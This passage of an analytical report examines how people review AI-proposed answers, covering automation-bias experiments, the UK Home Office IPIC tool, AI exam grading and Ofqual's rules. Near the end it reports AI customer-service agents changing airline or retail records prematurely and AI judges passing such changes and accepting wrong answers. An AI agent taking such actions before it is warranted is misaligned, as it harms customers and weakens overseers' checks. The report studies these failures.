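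The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also collected an unaided answer first, but two weeks before the AI-assisted one. It therefore shows how far an AI can shift experts' answers, but not whether experts would have stuck to an answer they had just given. The researchers simulated time pressure with a 10-second countdown on half of the images in each round.

The experts estimated the share of tumor cells more accurately with the AI's help. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The results looked worse when the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumor cells that one kind of DNA test needs. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced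 one.

Those 38 harmful switches make up the 7 percent rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. That rate is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so it must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, and experts' estimates would have varied somewhat after two weeks anyway, so some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI.

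Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but both groups were very small. There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI in general. On a measure similar to the weight of advice, the experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

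Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what happens when people judge before seeing the AI's answer, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine on November 13. In the study, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. A randomly assigned half saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and only then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

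The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then made it increasingly inaccurate. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Final accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, and judging first did not prevent the fall. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there is the share of AI errors that participants caught. Participants who judged first caught 52 percent, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65 percent.

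The trial doesn't prove that judging first does harm. The two groups' accuracy followed significantly different patterns over the four blocks, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The gap in the last block rests on 24 people per group whose scores varied widely, and a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.09. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. But the group that judged first did worse in the last block, where people most needed protection from the AI.

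In the group that judged first, participants' first answers did not get significantly less accurate over the four blocks. From the second block on, these first answers were more accurate than the final ones, because people often abandoned a right answer they had already recorded.

Their confidence in their first answers still declined, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent made people question themselves when they disagreed with the AI. If so, judging first could even make deference worse, because it shows people every disagreement with a machine they believe is nearly always right. Only 6 of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

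Real systems seldom fall from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The participants judged recordings without other information about the patient. An experienced teacher with a clear rubric might defend a first mark better than a medical student defends a first impression of a heart murmur.

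Even so, a first answer is most useful if the workflow keeps it. Suppose a teacher gives an 8, sees the AI's 5 and changes the mark to 6. If the system stores only the 6, the school loses the teacher's independent judgment. If it stores the 8 as well, the school can calculate how far the AI shifts teachers' marks. It can also send large disagreements to a second teacher instead of asking the first to reconsider alone. This is then independent review, with the costs and shared-error problems of that method, but no teacher has to defend a mark against an AI with a 96 percent label.

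### Letting the AI comment on a finished judgment

The third order was tested at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on peer reviews after the reviewers had submitted them. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews were eligible for comments. Of the 44,831 reviews submitted, 18,946 received comments.

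The system waited an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, so that the reviewer could fix typos first. It then worked in steps:

1. Two language models separately read the paper and the review, without the reviewer's scores, and listed vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.
2. Another model merged the lists, and a further one removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments.
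3. A last model put the remaining comments into a standard format, and automatic tests checked, for instance, that they were constructive and didn't just repeat the review.
4. If the comments passed, the system posted them where only the reviewer and the program chairs could see them. If they failed twice, it posted nothing.

Reviewers could ignore the comments, and the system never edited a review. Running it took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, not counting the reviewers' time.

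Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. They acted on about 12,000 of the 70,000 comments, as counted by a language model. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Thakkar and colleagues also drew 100 pairs of original and revised reviews from reviewers who had acted on more than 60 percent of their comments. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of those pairs, but that figure doesn't describe the typical review because of how the pairs were selected.

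The comments had little effect on verdicts. Reviewers in the feedback group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to edit a score before the authors replied (8.1 against 7.5 percent), but their average scores did not change significantly more. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

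This result is encouraging for a school that wants clearer explanations of marks without an AI influencing the marks themselves. It is much less useful to a school that wants the AI to catch wrong marks. The ICLR system was not meant to contest verdicts, and it rarely pointed out misunderstandings because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. The trial also lacked a correct verdict for each paper, so it can't show whether decisions improved.

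The content of the comment matters as well as its timing. "Say which step of the proof fails" prompts the reviewer to look again, whereas "this looks like a 5" gives them a competing verdict. Comments of the second kind recreate the order that failed in the heart-sound trial, which was to judge first and then see a proposal.

### The price of a rejection

A screen may let a reviewer accept with one click but ask for a correction, a reason or a form before they can reject. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a yes/no proposal is wrong. Getting the case right is worth V to the reviewer, and rejecting takes an extra effort k, measured in the same units. A reviewer who weighs these against each other will reject only if

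p > 1/2 + k/(2V)

If rejecting a proposal takes no more effort than accepting it, the reviewer rejects whenever the proposal is more likely wrong than right. If getting the case right is worth 25 minutes of work to them and a rejection takes 10 minutes longer than an acceptance, they reject only when they are more than 70 percent sure that the proposal is wrong, so they accept one that they think is 60 percent likely to be wrong. The extra effort leads them to overturn fewer correct proposals as well as fewer wrong ones, so it doesn't necessarily increase the total number of errors.

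Beck and colleagues tested this in the emissions experiment. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure and a question, such as whether a company's 2020 emissions in a certain category were 533, "according to the AI". The researchers varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- **Effort.** Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they called the AI's figure wrong. The others only had to say that it was wrong.
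- **First impression.** The AI's first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- **Bonus.** Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10 percent.

Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of them.

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, so they missed more wrong ones but overturned fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for those who didn't have to type, and a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other characteristics showed no difference. The abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), mentions the fewer corrections and the additional missed errors but not the similar accuracy, so readers who see only the abstract may think typing made people worse at the task.

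How the two effects balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. With four wrong figures and three right ones,

accuracy = (4c + 3(1 − o)) / 7

If typing lowers the catch rate c by 3 percentage points, accuracy stays the same only if the wrongful change rate o falls by 4 points. In a workflow with 10,000 proposals, of which 10 percent are wrong, the same two changes would lead reviewers to miss 30 more errors but spoil 360 fewer right answers. The extra effort would reduce total errors, and it would do more harm than good only if missing an error were more than 12 times as bad as spoiling a right answer.

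This calculation assumes that reviewers already change many right answers wrongly. A careful reviewer who wrongly changes only 2 percent of them cannot improve by 4 points. The gain in the experiment may also have depended on one unusually confusing table, in which the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of participants handled it correctly. Because only three of the seven figures were right, this one probably accounts for much of the wrongful change rate.

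Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the typing. They caught most of the garbled digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but fewer than a third of the errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. Making rejection easier won't help much when the reviewer doesn't recognize the error.

The bonus, like the AI's early record, made no clear difference. It was small and out of reach for most participants, so this is weak evidence about incentives in general. Participants may also have been trying hard already, in which case a bonus couldn't make up for their lack of knowledge.

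Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favorable views missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate overall, though skeptics overturned more correct figures.

This result doesn't establish that skeptics make the best reviewers. The researchers didn't assign people their attitudes, so something else about the skeptics may explain it. The AI was also wrong in most of the tables that counted, which favored skeptics. Where an AI is right 95 percent of the time, the skeptics' greater tendency to change correct answers would do much more harm, and they might well perform worse overall than other reviewers. Mixing reviewers with different attitudes, as Beck and colleagues recommend, seems safer than selecting for one attitude.

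### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK immigration tool IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) also makes rejecting a recommendation more burdensome, and the stakes are much higher. It applies predefined "business rules" to the records of people subject to immigration control and recommends what officials should do. Its recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal from the country and access to services. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organization Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the tools that the immigration system uses or is trying out.

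Much of what the public knows about the review step comes from the campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year requesting documents from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one.

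The first difference adds to the workload of anyone who disagrees. Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations a day, and accepting one takes 3 minutes while rejecting one takes 10 because it requires an explanation. An official who rejects eight of them works 42 minutes longer than a colleague who rejects two. Officials with a backlog and a daily target therefore have a strong reason to accept doubtful recommendations.

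The second difference affects officials who change their minds. Once the shorter period has passed, an official who wrongly accepted a recommendation can no longer reverse that decision, but one who rejected a recommendation can still accept it. Late changes of mind can therefore only increase the number of acceptances. This is a particular problem because evidence against a recommendation may arrive late, for instance when the person affected finds a lawyer.

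The emissions experiment, in which extra effort did not lower accuracy, is a weak defense of the design because accuracy there counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Wrongly accepting a recommendation to detain someone can do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it and looking at the case again later. The two rules show which way the design pushes officials, but not how many decisions it changes. The Home Office could measure this by giving some officials a form that treats both answers alike and comparing their decisions with their colleagues'.

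According to Privacy International, the Home Office refused to disclose more about the recommendations because migrants could use the information to "game" the system by submitting false details. The Home Office cites the performance of a public task and substantial public interest as its legal justification. Neither argument explains why officials must give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. The most plausible explanation is that the department has more to learn from rejections because they point to faults in the rules. But an accepted recommendation can be faulty too, and nobody will learn from it if officials never have to say why they agreed.

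Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, on August 18, 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls the two differences in IPIC "design nudges" and argues that they discourage adequate scrutiny. It says the tagging tool restricts reviewers further because they can only accept or reject its recommendation. The group wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. The dispute is partly about whether such a review counts as a human decision.

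Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* mentions an investigation only in its headline. The article reports the complaint and includes no reply from the Home Office, which its reporters asked for comment. As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published a decision on IPIC.

The ICO did reprimand the Home Office on November 25, 2026, over a different system, Helios, which border officers use to check travelers. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), inaccurate records had led officers to wrongly detain people for additional checks. Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. After the switch in October 2024, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and there was no dedicated system for reporting mistakes to them.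 The department also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to say whose record was wrong.

In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer make corrections. The Home Office acknowledged that other mistakes may have gone unreported because staff didn't know how to report them. The reprimand doesn't directly concern IPIC, but it shows that a workflow can fail when disagreeing with a record takes more effort or knowledge than its users have. A count of successful corrections would have made the records look more accurate than they were.

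### Making the two answers cost the same

The simplest remedy is to make accepting and rejecting the AI's proposal take equal effort. Beck and colleagues tested one version of this by letting half of their participants reject a figure without typing a new one. These participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and they were no more accurate overall. Equal effort therefore suits tasks where missed errors do more harm than needless changes, but it may be a poor choice where the AI is very accurate and both mistakes matter equally.

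Someone still has to supply the right answer after a proposal is rejected. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the proposals and another could correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a proposal doesn't create work for the person who rejects it. They did not test this. A school could also make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing by having teachers type a mark for every answer, even when they agree with the AI. This takes more time, and the experiment can't show whether it would help, since teachers could copy the proposed mark.

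Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances takes less time than asking for them on every acceptance, but it does little to make rejection more attractive if every rejection still needs a reason. In the earlier example, explaining a rejection took 10 minutes. If officials also had to explain one acceptance in ten, an acceptance would take one extra minute on average, and the gap would shrink only from 10 minutes to 9. An official who needed to be 70 percent sure before rejecting would then need to be 68 percent sure. The main benefit would be that the explanations would show whether officials had looked at the case.

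To remove the gap, the Home Office could have officials explain the same share of acceptances and rejections. Explaining one decision in ten would take an average of one minute per case, whether the official accepted or rejected. The software should choose these cases before the official answers and request the reason afterward, so that officials can't avoid writing one by changing their answer. The department would lose most of its explanations of rejections, but officials could still pick a category from a short list for every decision.

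A form can also start with neither answer selected. If "accept" is preselected, a reviewer who clicks through without reading approves the proposal. With nothing selected, they must at least make a choice, which takes almost no time. Beck and colleagues tested neither this nor sampled reasons, and the heart-sound trial varied only the order of judgment, so the case for both relies on reasoning about incentives. A blank form won't stop anyone who has decided to accept everything.

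For decisions like those that IPIC informs, it may be better to require extra work for certain outcomes than for disagreeing with the tool. An official who decides to detain someone or remove them from the country would have to write down the reasons, whether or not the tool recommended it. This would deliberately make one answer take more work than the other again, but the difference would favor the person who stands to lose the most from a mistake.

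## Reviewing grades proposed by AI

A mark that an AI proposes typically goes through six steps before it is final, and each step tends to produce its own kind of error.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Examiners write the criteria and a model answer | A criterion assumes knowledge that only the teachers have, or the answer key is wrong |
| Transcription | The AI reads the student's handwriting | It drops a line or invents one |
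| Proposed score | The AI awards points for each criterion | It rejects a valid alternative or gives full credit for half an answer |
| Teacher's decision | A teacher keeps or changes the points | The teacher keeps a wrong mark or spoils a right one |
| Moderation | Markers compare their standards | Markers agree only because they saw the same proposals |
| Appeal | The student asks for another look | Whoever rechecks the mark repeats the mistake |

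### Errors that arise before the teacher looks

Teachers often fill gaps in a rubric from memory. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a tool that helps teaching assistants comment on economics essays at the University of Michigan. One criterion asked for "a thorough welfare analysis". The teaching assistants knew from the course that this meant consumer surplus, producer surplus and deadweight loss, but a language model might accept an essay that discussed only deadweight loss. So the researchers and instructors rewrote criteria to state what they expected.

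Assistants overturned an average of 4.74 of the AI's roughly 35 judgments per essay on first drafts of the first assignment, and 0.67 on the second assignment. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the clearer rubrics, but the second assignment also had a different topic and may have been easier to judge.

A wrong answer key does more damage than a vague criterion. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five language models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Without a key, the models' average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7 percent of the available points. A correct key cut this to 8.3 percent. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the key, for instance by flipping a sign, the error rose to 31.6 percent because the models largely followed it. The answers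 came from an older AI model, so the exact rates may not hold for students. But a wrong key would lower the marks of everyone who answered correctly, and the marking would still look consistent.

When AI grades handwritten work, misreading is often a bigger problem than misjudgment. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on photographed work from two university courses. The best model agreed with the instructors on 95 percent of rubric items, and 87 percent of its errors came from misreading the page. Given one sideways photo, a model produced a correct answer that the student hadn't written. A teacher who checks the score only against the AI's transcript won't catch such an error, so the teacher needs to see the photo.

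If errors were randomly distributed, at 95 percent accuracy per item, about 26 percent of answers with six rubric items would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in bad photos, though, so fewer answers have errors but some have several. Sending every blurred or rotated photo to a person would therefore be an easy precaution. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), which covers quizzes by nearly 800 calculus students, also reports trouble reading diagrams and inconsistent partial credit when students solve a problem in different ways.

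The proposed score can also change from one run to the next, which a teacher who sees only one run can't notice. Mühlhoff reports in *New Article* that two widely used tools, FelloFish and Edaira, gave substantially different assessments of identical texts.

### The exam that left 70 percent to people

Schools can try to limit these errors by letting the AI decide only the marks it is likely to get right. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, tested this on a first-year exam at ETH Zürich. GPT-5 marked four open-ended problems using the teaching assistants' rubric and gave an average total of 7.89 points, against the assistants' 7.35. The two sets of totals were closely related (R² of about 0.85), but a few pairs differed widely. The researchers judged this level of agreement adequate for low-stakes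 feedback but not for a high-stakes exam.

They then added a filter with two tests. First, the AI's score on a rubric item had to reach a threshold, so the AI could award a point alone but couldn't refuse one alone. Second, the score had to be unsurprising for that student. The filter measured surprise with item response theory, a standard method in testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of each item:

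expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

risk = |AI's score − expected score|

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0. A strong student with θ = 2 has an expected score of 0.88, so a full point from the AI carries a risk of 0.12. For a weaker student with θ = −1, the expected score is 0.27 and the same full point carries a risk of 0.73. If the school accepts risks up to 0.3, the strong student's point stands and a person reviews the weaker student's.

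With strict settings, the marks the AI settled were as accurate as human marks, but about 70 percent of the items still went to people. The matched data covered 342 exams with 19 rubric items each, so people would have had to mark about 4,500 of the 6,500 items.

The filter also treats identical answers differently depending on how the student did on the rest of the exam. A wrongly generous mark is more likely to go uncorrected for a strong student than for a weak one. The expected scores come from the AI's own marking, so if the AI is too generous to nearly everyone on one item, those marks will look normal and pass the filter.

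A better-designed exam could lower the 70 percent figure. Most of the points came from multiple-choice questions, and many students skipped some or all of the open-ended questions, which made scores on those questions harder to predict. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest giving the open-ended questions slightly more weight and separate time, with more intermediate steps in the rubric and clearer places to write.

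Larger projects use similar filters. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes an unnamed project that automatically referred low-confidence responses to people. Across tens of thousands of responses, the marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 percent of the time. The result is promising, but the association promotes technology in assessment, and its account omits how many responses people had to mark. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the project saved more work than the Zürich filter would have.

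### What teachers did with a wrong mark

The Zürich filter sends every point that the AI proposes to withhold to a person. The experiment by Goulas and colleagues with 1,339 Greek teachers suggests that people may be too ready to agree with the AI in exactly these cases.

Each teacher first marked a sample exercise, which showed how lenient they normally were. They then reviewed an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10 on work in their own subject, with a list of the parts that were correct. The researchers randomly assigned whether the work deserved an 8 or a 2, and whether the 5 was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. They called the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair one the grading fairness gap.

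| The proposed 5 was | Gap with colleague's label | Gap with AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22 percent larger after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. The effect is statistically significant with or without the teachers' personal characteristics in the model, but the 22 percent figure makes its size look more certain than it is.

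When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, though in a combined analysis the label mattered more when the score was harsh. The paper describes teachers as correcting lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but their marks were still nearly two points from the fair one on average.

The AI label therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap. Teachers shown a harsh 5 from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, and labelling the 5 as an AI's score added 0.30. No group marked the work without a proposed score, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.38 points came from seeing the 5. But hiding the source of a proposed score would probably narrow the gap much less than hiding the score itself.

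Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. After marking, the teachers rated the ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions of the score's source, and said how well they understood its reasoning. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh scores, and perceived responsibility for 47 percent. The researchers estimated each figure separately, so the two overlap.

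This explanation is much less well supported than the main result. The teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the score was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred because the AI seemed more able. The researchers call the analysis suggestive.

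The teachers generally disliked AI grading, rating their willingness to allow it at −1.03 and its ethical acceptability at −1.33 on a scale from −5 to 5. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect on the others. These differences between groups are uncertain, so they don't justify choosing a school's reviewers by age or confidence.

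The experiment also used a vignette, a short invented case with no real student. Each teacher reviewed one exercise, and finishing the survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity regardless of how well they marked. In real grading, teachers see many proposals from the same AI and learn something about its record. They also work under time pressure and without a list of correct parts, which could make them rely more on the AI or more on their own judgment.

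In a workflow like the one in Zürich, hiding the AI's scores from the people who review doubtful items would be sensible. It would add little work, since they have to read those answers anyway.

### FeedbackWriter in a real course

FeedbackWriter gives assistants a separate judgment on each criterion instead of a single mark. The AI highlights the relevant sentences, labels the criterion as met or missing, and drafts a comment, usually a question that hints at the gap without revealing the answer. The final comment and score boxes start empty, so nothing the AI writes reaches a student unless an assistant inserts it. But the "met" or "missing" label is already filled in and stays unless someone changes it.

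Lu and colleagues tested the tool from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 assistants. They randomly chose which assistants would use it for the first assignment, while the others worked on a similar screen without AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second assignment. All the assistants had the same detailed rubrics and a collection of comments from earlier years.

The assistants kept 88.7 percent of the AI's judgments and changed 11.3 percent. They inserted 3,141 AI comments, about half of all the comments they gave, and 1,348 from the collection. Their feedback averaged 286 words per essay with the AI and 157 without it. With the AI, they also gave more hints about what to do next and revealed the answer less often.

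Students who got this feedback improved their essays more. Their scores rose from 47 percent on the first draft to 69 percent on the final one, while the other group's scores rose from 50 to 67 percent. After adjustment, the advantage was about 5 percentage points, or half a standard deviation. But they did no better than the other group on a later test of the same material, and the assistants saved no time.

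The gain in essay quality is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4o both advised the assistants and scored the drafts. Its comments pointed students toward criteria it had flagged as missing, and it then scored the new drafts on whether they met those criteria. Lu and colleagues reply that the students wrote the essays themselves and that the AI's comments didn't contain the solutions. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was favoring its own wording, but some students may still have simply learned to satisfy its interpretation of the rubric.

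The researchers also cite the 88.7 percent as evidence that the AI's scores are valid, but the assistants had seen the AI's judgments. An expert who scored 60 of the essays for the study disagreed with the AI on 15.4 percent of judgments. If those essays were typical and the expert was right, the assistants missed at least a quarter of the AI's errors, even if every change they made was correct. In interviews, the assistants said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgment. The logs can't confirm this, because they record a kept judgment the same way whether or not the assistant checked it.

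The assistants preferred an AI that was too strict. They found it easy to check a criterion the AI marked as missing, but they might skip one it wrongly marked as met. The Greek results suggest caution, since teachers there were less willing to correct a harsh AI score. FeedbackWriter may avoid part of that problem by pointing reviewers to specific sentences they can check.

The tool also made the assistants' scores more consistent with one another, though seeing the same proposals could have that effect without making the scores any better. The disagreements were more useful because they showed where the rubric was unclear. In a preliminary study without the tool, one assistant thought a "well-reasoned solution" needed a full explanation, while another thought naming a solution was enough. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps in cases where the AI and the assistants disagree.

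### Who may award the mark

In September 2023, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, told all awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of exams for regulated qualifications breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024). Marking decisions require human judgment, and Ofqual was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It repeated the rule in a January 2026 working paper on AI in marking (Ofqual, 2026).

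Ofqual published a new version of its AI policy on July 16, 2026. The announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same", so the ban apparently still stands.

The rule depends on Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway, an awarding body, says the rule also covers work marked by schools and colleges. Because the definition includes reviewing, it seems to allow an examiner to approve marks that an AI proposes. But it sets no minimum amount of reviewing, so an examiner who approves hundreds of marks an hour might still meet it. A system that accepts some marks automatically, like the filter tested in Zürich, would presumably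 break the rule for those marks, since no person judges them.

Ofqual is more open to AI in other roles. In an article for Tes, it called AI promising for quality assurance and marker training but "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking". In quality assurance, the examiner marks first and the AI looks for marks that need a second opinion.

In England and Wales, the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints, from deciding matters of academic judgment. A student who thinks an essay deserved a 65 instead of a 58 therefore can't ask the Office for a better mark. But if the marker accepted an AI's 58 without reading the essay, the student could argue that nobody exercised academic judgment. To answer that complaint, which would be about procedure, the university would need a record of what the marker did. One FeedbackWriter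 assistant said that comments attached to particular sentences made it easier to reconstruct the reasoning when a student asked for a regrade.

### Comparing AI with human markers

The best argument for letting AI propose marks is that human marking can be very unreliable. In another part of the study by Yeadon and colleagues, five experienced markers graded sets of short physics essays. Pairs of markers differed by an average of 6.84 marks out of 100. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so a student's rank depended mostly on who did the marking.

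On their own, the AI models marked much more harshly than people, with an average mark of 52.4 compared with 66.3. After the researchers showed them five marked sets of essays as examples, the models' average mark was only 3.2 points from the human average, but their ranking of the essays still had almost no relationship to the human ranking. The models had mostly learned which marks are common, and giving every student a 66 without reading the essays would probably work about as well. The 3.2-point error is smaller than the 6.84 points between two people, but the two figures measure different things, because averaging five people's marks removes much of their individual variation.

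AI did much better on physics questions with definite answers. With the correct answer key, the best model's marks differed from the reference mark by 6.5 percent of the available points, compared with 5.1 percent for individual human markers. The comparison favors the human markers because the reference was the majority vote of three markers, including the one being compared.

According to the OECD, 40 percent of teachers in its member countries say too much marking is a source of stress. The e-Assessment Association adds that human markers get tired and that their standards drift. AI proposals could help with both problems, but FeedbackWriter improved the feedback without saving time, so schools should measure any time savings before counting on them.

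The OECD also warns that AI grading may amplify racial, gender and socioeconomic biases. People have these biases too, so a comparison of AI and human markers should report each one's errors separately for each group of students. A low average error could hide a large error for a small group.

Researchers must also decide what a mark is supposed to measure. Among the Greek teachers who wrote reservations about AI grading, three out of four said it would overlook individual circumstances or other moral considerations. Some mentioned illness or a difficult home. Ignoring such circumstances is a flaw if the mark should reflect them, but an advantage in an exam where only the answer should count.

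A fair test would use real student work, including bad photos. One group of people would mark it without the AI, a second group would mark it with the AI's proposals, and the AI would mark it alone. A separate panel that had seen none of those marks would set the reference marks, with enough members to show how far competent markers normally differ. The results should include how well each method ranks the students, how often it puts someone on the wrong side of a grade boundary, and how long it takes.

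None of these studies meets all of those conditions. The Zürich researchers assumed that the teaching assistants' decisions were always correct, so they counted the AI as wrong whenever an assistant had made the mistake. The FeedbackWriter trial had no group that received feedback from the AI alone, so it can't show whether the assistants' 2,747 corrections were worth the time they spent checking.

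## Keeping early proposals from becoming fixed

When a teacher accepts a wrong proposed mark of 5, the harm may stop with one student. It spreads if the department later treats that mark as the standard for similar answers, or if a developer trains the next grading model on it. This is premature lock-in, in which a proposal becomes hard to reverse before anyone has properly tested it. It can happen while a reviewer is still working on a case, as an organization's decisions accumulate, or when a model's approved outputs are used to train the next one. These three cases need different remedies, since asking a teacher to reconsider one answer won't remove last year's mistakes from a training set.

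### Within a case

Reviewers who see a proposed answer first search less widely for others. A teacher who sees "proof fails at step 3" will look at step 3 and may never notice that step 2 already proves the result another way. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in which analysts listed the topics in a set of texts, and those who had seen a language model's list produced different lists from those who hadn't.

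AI agents have the same weakness, and it is easier to measure in them because researchers can choose their starting point. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes tests on agents that research a question over many steps. The researchers ranked five competing hypotheses by plausibility. When an ordinary agent started from the least plausible one, later evidence overturned 46.4 percent of the conclusions it had accepted. DeepRewind is a software layer that holds back risky conclusions before later steps build on them, and undoes the affected work when new evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion. It cut premature conclusions by 26.2 percentage points when agents started from the least plausible hypothesis, and by 59.1 percent in relative terms across two benchmarks.

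A checkpoint just before the agent acts seems to achieve less. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), customer-service agents changed airline or retail records prematurely in 11.1 percent of episodes. The researchers added gates that checked the evidence for a change, asked the agent to fix a rejected change, or handed the case to a person, but the gates did not significantly reduce the rate. An AI judge that read the conversations also passed at least 10 of the 11 changes that people had confirmed were premature.

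AI judges accept far fewer wrong answers when they must commit to their own answer before seeing the proposed one. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judge that saw a candidate answer first accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, even when it reasoned step by step. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2 percent. Participants in the heart-sound trial, by contrast, could revise their first answers and often gave up correct ones. But a judge that must stick to a wrong first answer will reject correct candidates and accept those that share its mistake.

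People don't always defer to an AI's proposals. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers who labeled posts before seeing the AI's labels changed only about 16 percent of their own afterward, and their final labels still differed from the AI's about half the time. This shows that the researchers exercised independent judgment, but not whether they should have changed more labels.

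### Within an organization

Accepted decisions turn into precedents, sometimes automatically. *Goldsmith* (2026) describes annotation software that looks up previously reviewed labels and gives them to the AI as references for new items. This makes labels more consistent, but mistakes that reviewers approved can also become references. Goldsmith limits the damage by testing any change to a category's definition against a separate set of trusted labels.

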